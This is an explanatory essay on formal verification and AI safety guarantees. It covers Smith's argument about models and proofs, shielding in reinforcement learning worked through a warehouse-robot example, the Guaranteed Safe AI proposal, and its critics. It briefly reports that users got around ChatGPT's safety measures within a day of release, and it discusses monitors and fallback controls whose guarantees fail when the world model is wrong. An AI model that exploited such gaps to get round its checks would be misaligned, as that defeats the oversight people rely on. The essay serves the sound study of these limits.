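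The reasoning about guards in the passport app suggests that a model is inadequate for a decision if it gives the same description to two scenes that need different actions. "Bicycle in the next lane" describes both a cyclist riding along the lane and a woman pushing a bicycle across it. The car can pass the first but has to brake for the second.

To apply this test, someone has to think of the second scene. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of crossing. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even a formal proof that a plan is safe would cover only the possibilities in the model.

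Quartey suggests using failures to find what the robot's model is missing. If the robot repeatedly can't find a way to grip a book, it could check for an obstacle around the book. If an action has an unexpected result, the model may lack some property of the object. He also warns that a robot shouldn't treat failing to observe an object as evidence that the object is absent. Agreement between the robot's components may also mislead it. If it has identified the wrong book, its interpretation of the request, its movements and its updated map may all agree because they share that mistake.

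These are mostly proposals for future research, but one of Quartey's simulated demonstrations shows part of the idea. After a robot opened a door and moved on to its next task, the simulation closed the door. The robot's updated estimate of the scene no longer fitted its plan, so it made a new plan and reopened the door. It could do this because its designers had included the door's position in the model. Discovering a property that nobody had included would be harder. Learning from failure is also acceptable only when the failure does little damage, as when a robot drops a book, so a car can't learn this way that pedestrians cross between crosswalks.

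## Safety proofs and the world models they assume

When a failure would be too damaging to learn from, engineers would like to prove in advance that it can't happen. Computer scientists can prove that some programs meet their specifications for every possible input. Smith (1985) opens *The Limits of Correctness* with a false alarm and explains why even a perfect proof of this kind can leave people in danger.

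### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat had reasons to doubt it: the system was new, international tension wasn't particularly high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They didn't launch a counter-attack. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which the system's designers hadn't predicted.

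Nobody had proved the station's software correct, but Smith argues that a proof wouldn't have helped. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and people write the specification in terms of a model of the world. If the specification for Thule had been "report missiles whenever strong echoes arrive from above the horizon", a program that met it perfectly would still have reported the moon as missiles.

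Smith places the model between the computer and the world. Proofs deal with the relation between the computer and the model, but he says nobody has a theory of the relation between the model and the world. The model leaves out details because nobody can calculate with all of them, yet the computer acts in a world where those details are present. For example, some traffic lights rely on metal detectors under the road. An engineer could prove that the light always turns green within a minute of a detection, and a cyclist whose bicycle contains too little iron to be detected could still wait all night.

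Wanting a proof can also distort the specification, because it is easier to prove that a program raises the voltage on a wire by three volts than that it launches a missile only if an attack is real. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software accidents, later made a similar point in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. She wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

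Smith's remark about the missing theory is slightly too strong, since scientists test models by experiment, and statistics can measure how much support a test gives. He acknowledges that a robot arm can use a camera or a force sensor to check whether a wheel is where its model placed it, much like the learned checks on predicted scenes. But this evidence comes from observation and isn't part of the proof. The passport app's theorems have the same gap, because the app's designers supply the set of possible worlds.

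### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Some errors are unacceptable even during training. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, block them with a guard that they call a shield. One of their examples is a hot-water tank, where the agent controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy. They build its shield in four steps:

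1. They write a safety rule in formal logic. The tank must never run dry or reach its 100-litre limit, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.
2. They write an abstract model of the environment. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model can omit how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because the rule doesn't involve energy.
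3. A program treats the problem as a game against the environment, which may do anything the model permits. It removes every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which no action is certain to avoid the removed ones, and repeats this until nothing changes. From the remaining states, the controller can always keep to the rule.
4. While the agent runs, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these remaining states. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

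The third step makes the shield act before anything has visibly gone wrong. Once the valve opens, water must flow in for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody is using any. From 93 litres the level could reach 99, which is acceptable, but from 94 it could reach 100, which is not, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

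The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on robots in small grids, a simulated car and a submarine video game. The shielded agents followed their safety rules and performed at least as well as unshielded ones. All the tests were simulations, and in the grids the abstract model matched the environment exactly, so they don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

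### A warehouse robot on nine squares

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor:

| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | A1: start | A2 | A3 |
| **Middle** | B1 | B2: conveyor belt | B3: baling press |
| **South** | C1 | C2 | C3: delivery point |

The safety rule is that the robot must never enter the press at B3. In the model, the robot can wait or move one square north, south, east or west. Every move succeeds unless a wall blocks it, in which case the robot stays where it is. The belt at B2 carries anything on it into the press.

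The program first removes B3. It then removes B2, because a robot on the belt ends up in the press whatever it does. The robot can wait safely on any of the other seven squares, so the calculation stops there. The shield has to block only five moves: three onto the belt (from A2, B1 and C2) and two straight into the press (from A3 and C3).

The robot starts on one of the seven squares, and every permitted move from those squares ends on one of them, so it never enters the press, even if it chooses its moves at random. If it tries to drive south from A2, it waits instead. With practice, it learns to go around the belt through B1, C1 and C2.

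Suppose somebody mops the floor. When the robot moves east, its wheels now sometimes slip and it ends up one square to the north. At C2 it heads for the delivery point, and the shield permits the move because C3 is safe. The robot slips onto the belt, which carries it into the press. The proof is still valid and the shield followed its specification, but the model didn't include the slip to the north.

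Alshiekh and colleagues' proof covers this case, since it allows the rule to fail only after the environment has departed from the model. Worryingly, after that departure their construction counts the game as won and permits every action. Suppose the robot's first slip takes it harmlessly from C1 to B1. A shield that follows the construction exactly would then let it drive east from B1 onto the belt, even after the floor had dried. The passport app's guard had the same weakness when it accepted reports that its designers hadn't expected. It would be safer to stop the robot after the first slip and call someone to look at the floor.

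The designers could instead add the slip to the model and recompute the shield. The new shield would block the robot from moving east from C2, because that move might now lead to the belt. The only other way to the delivery point is through the press, so the robot would be safe on a wet floor but could no longer deliver parcels.

To make deliveries possible, the designers could accept a small risk. If the robot slips on one in 1,000 eastward moves from C2, a single delivery is 99.9% safe, but the chance of at least one accident in 500 deliveries is $1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$. The designers must decide whether that is acceptable, and they can get the one-in-1,000 figure only by measuring how often the robot slips.

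### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees of this general kind for much more capable AI systems. They describe three components:

- A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, for the system's compliance with the specification relative to the world model.

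The AI system can remain a black box, like the learning agent behind a shield, because its output must pass the verifier before it affects anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues start their case for this approach with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests also depend on new inputs resembling the ones the testers tried, which is a poor assumption if someone is looking for an exception. As a precedent, they point out that about 25% of American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4%. Better materials and inspections probably helped too, so the comparison doesn't show how much theory achieved by itself.

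They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want in every situation |
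| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read and check |

For strong guarantees, they want a verifier at level 8 or above. The warehouse shield's verifier reaches at least level 9 because the probability of failure under its world model is zero. It stays at that level even when someone mops the floor and the model becomes inaccurate. A high verifier level therefore doesn't compensate for a bad world model.

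A few useful claims can be proved without a world model. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy demonstration in which software extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned for addition and rewrote it as ordinary code. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training examples. This result is mathematical, so no event in the world could make it false. A proof that a robot won't injure anyone does need a world model, because the claim depends on where people are standing.

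### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such guarantees are unrealistic in the near term for the threats that matter most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but their proofs did not cover the atmosphere, the ground or a possible short circuit. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If verification removed all software failures and nothing else changed, about 40% of missions would still fail.

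Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that screens DNA sequences before synthesis and verifies that each one's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body contains about 36 trillion cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection, estimating that biologists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA.

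Even a perfect simulator would need the right starting data. Dickson points out that Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took years and filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill 1.4 billion terabytes, and it would soon be out of date because the brain changes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a perfect model of physics doesn't supply these starting conditions. They would infer the conditions from observations, with cautious allowances for error.

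One commenter on Dickson's essay called it a straw man because the proposal also includes narrower aims, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Dickson's objection does work against the broad claim that a sequence is harmless, which Dalrymple and colleagues make. It is weak against a machine that compares each order with a fixed list, because proving that the comparison works requires no model of the human body. But a newly designed virus that isn't on the list could pass the check without violating the specification.

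Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives another reply in the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay. He says engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. An untrusted AI system could submit a design with a proof for a small trusted program to check. This is a good division of labour, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. He also argues that physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena. Another commenter doubts that this helps much in practice, because engineers usually rely on measurements at the scale they care about instead of deriving everything from particle physics.

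Another objection in that discussion is that programmers can prove a program does what they specify, but proving that it never harms anything else is much harder. The commenter imagines a program that sends a series of innocent-looking requests to a database server and triggers a fault nobody knew about. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every server the program might contact. The warehouse rule has a simpler version of this problem. It doesn't mention people, so a robot could obey it while running over a worker's foot.

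In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young goes further and argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified versions of the problem a system faces in checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because engineers often solve particular cases of NP-complete problems and, as Omohundro points out, can choose which systems to build.

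### How far the replies go

Dalrymple and colleagues' general answer to doubts about world models is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a cleaner who reads "the robot always ends up where it meant to go" can object that the floor is sometimes wet. She couldn't find that assumption by looking at a neural network's weights.

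They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because a system may need to know about only one weakness to carry out a dangerous plan, while a safety proof has to cover all of them.

Each of their more specific replies has a drawback. The first is to make the model conservative. Human behaviour is too complex to predict precisely, so the model can include a set of things a person might do, and the specification must then hold for all of them. In the warehouse, this approach made the robot safe on a wet floor but kept it from delivering anything. A person can do far more than slip one square north, so a robot working near people might have very few permitted moves.

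A designer can also put a number on the model's possible errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is proven safe for $n$ steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

Suppose a system takes one step per second and $\epsilon$ is one in a million. Over a day, or 86,400 steps, the guarantee is only about 92%. To reach 99.9%, $\epsilon$ would have to be about one in 86 million. The limit must also hold at every step, not just on average over the year, so if a robot slips only on wet days, $\epsilon$ has to cover the wettest day.

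Monitoring can detect some errors before they cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and handing control to a simpler backup system when they appear. The backup needs its own specification and a model with weaker assumptions, because a moving car, for example, can't just switch off. In the warehouse, a monitor would catch a harmless slip at C1, but if the first slip happened at C2, the robot would already be on the belt by the time the monitor detected it.

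They also suggest giving permission for a limited time and verifying the system again before each renewal. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the guarantee for a single hour is about 99.6%. Over 24 consecutive hours it falls back to 92%, unless the hourly check includes a new observation that can reveal a fault in the model.

The most practical reply is to choose narrow tasks. For example, a verifier could check that a program translated into another language does the same thing as the original. This is still difficult, but both programs are available in full, and the model mainly has to describe their permitted inputs. Proving that only someone with the right credentials can log in to a machine is similar, although the proof doesn't rule out logins with stolen credentials.

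### Demonstrations from 2026

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates a shield's formal model from a simulated grid world, so the user doesn't have to write or read it. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal along a slippery cliff without falling into lava. In another, it had to avoid an opponent, and the shield assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The tool computes the shield once, before training, and lets the user set a threshold for how strict it is.

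The model in the cliff test includes slipping, so that shield can allow for it. But the tool can include slipping only because the simulator already contains a rule for it. A real warehouse floor has no source code to generate a model from, so somebody would have to build the model by observing the robot on that floor.

Other proofs from 2026 concern software, where people can describe the relevant world almost completely. They include Garby and colleagues' work on keeping secrets and Alglave and Cousot's on guards.

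Robots work in a world that doesn't come with such a description. Quartey has built a system that translates an instruction into explicit constraints, such as a region to avoid on the way to the sofa, and plans a route that satisfies them. People can inspect the robot's interpretation before it moves. A second system updates the robot's map between tasks. It uses the plan to predict the physical change, reconciles the rest of the scene with the available evidence, and only then commits the new map. Quartey describes the aim as robots whose behaviour people can assess "under the assumptions of their models", which is what a proof about a plan can offer.

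These results are useful but much more limited than the largest applications Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which include an AI system that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. Proving such an intervention safe would require a trustworthy model of how the whole climate would respond.

### Dividing a safety claim

"This robot won't enter the press next year" sounds like one claim, but it has several parts that need different kinds of support:

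| Part of the claim | How to establish it |
|---|---|
| If the model is right, every permitted move keeps the robot on the seven safe squares | Proof |
| The shield's code blocks the right five moves | Proof, if the computer hardware works |
| The position sensor reports the correct square | Measurement |
| The robot moves only in the ways the model includes | Measurement |

Whether staying out of the press is enough protection is a separate matter, which the warehouse staff can judge better than a verifier.

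Measuring a low failure rate takes more trials than people often expect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million miles would have about a 37% chance of passing that test. A test of about three million miles would reduce that chance to 5%. Likewise, about 3,000 eastward moves from C2 without a slip would be good evidence that the robot slips less than once in 1,000 moves under the same conditions.

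A proof can greatly reduce testing. Without a shield, the warehouse would have to retest the robot's behaviour after every update to its learning software, because the new version might choose a route the old one never tried. The shield's proof covers every sequence of permitted moves, so the same measurements of the sensor and the wheels are enough for all versions. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that developers could save costs by reusing specifications and verification methods for each new AI system.

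The measurements remain valid only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to the cars, which would make the earlier miles a poor guide. In the warehouse, nobody could tell from 3,000 moves on a dry floor how the robot would move on a wet one. Somebody has to think of testing it on a wet floor, with the press switched off, to discover the slip before the robot reaches the belt.
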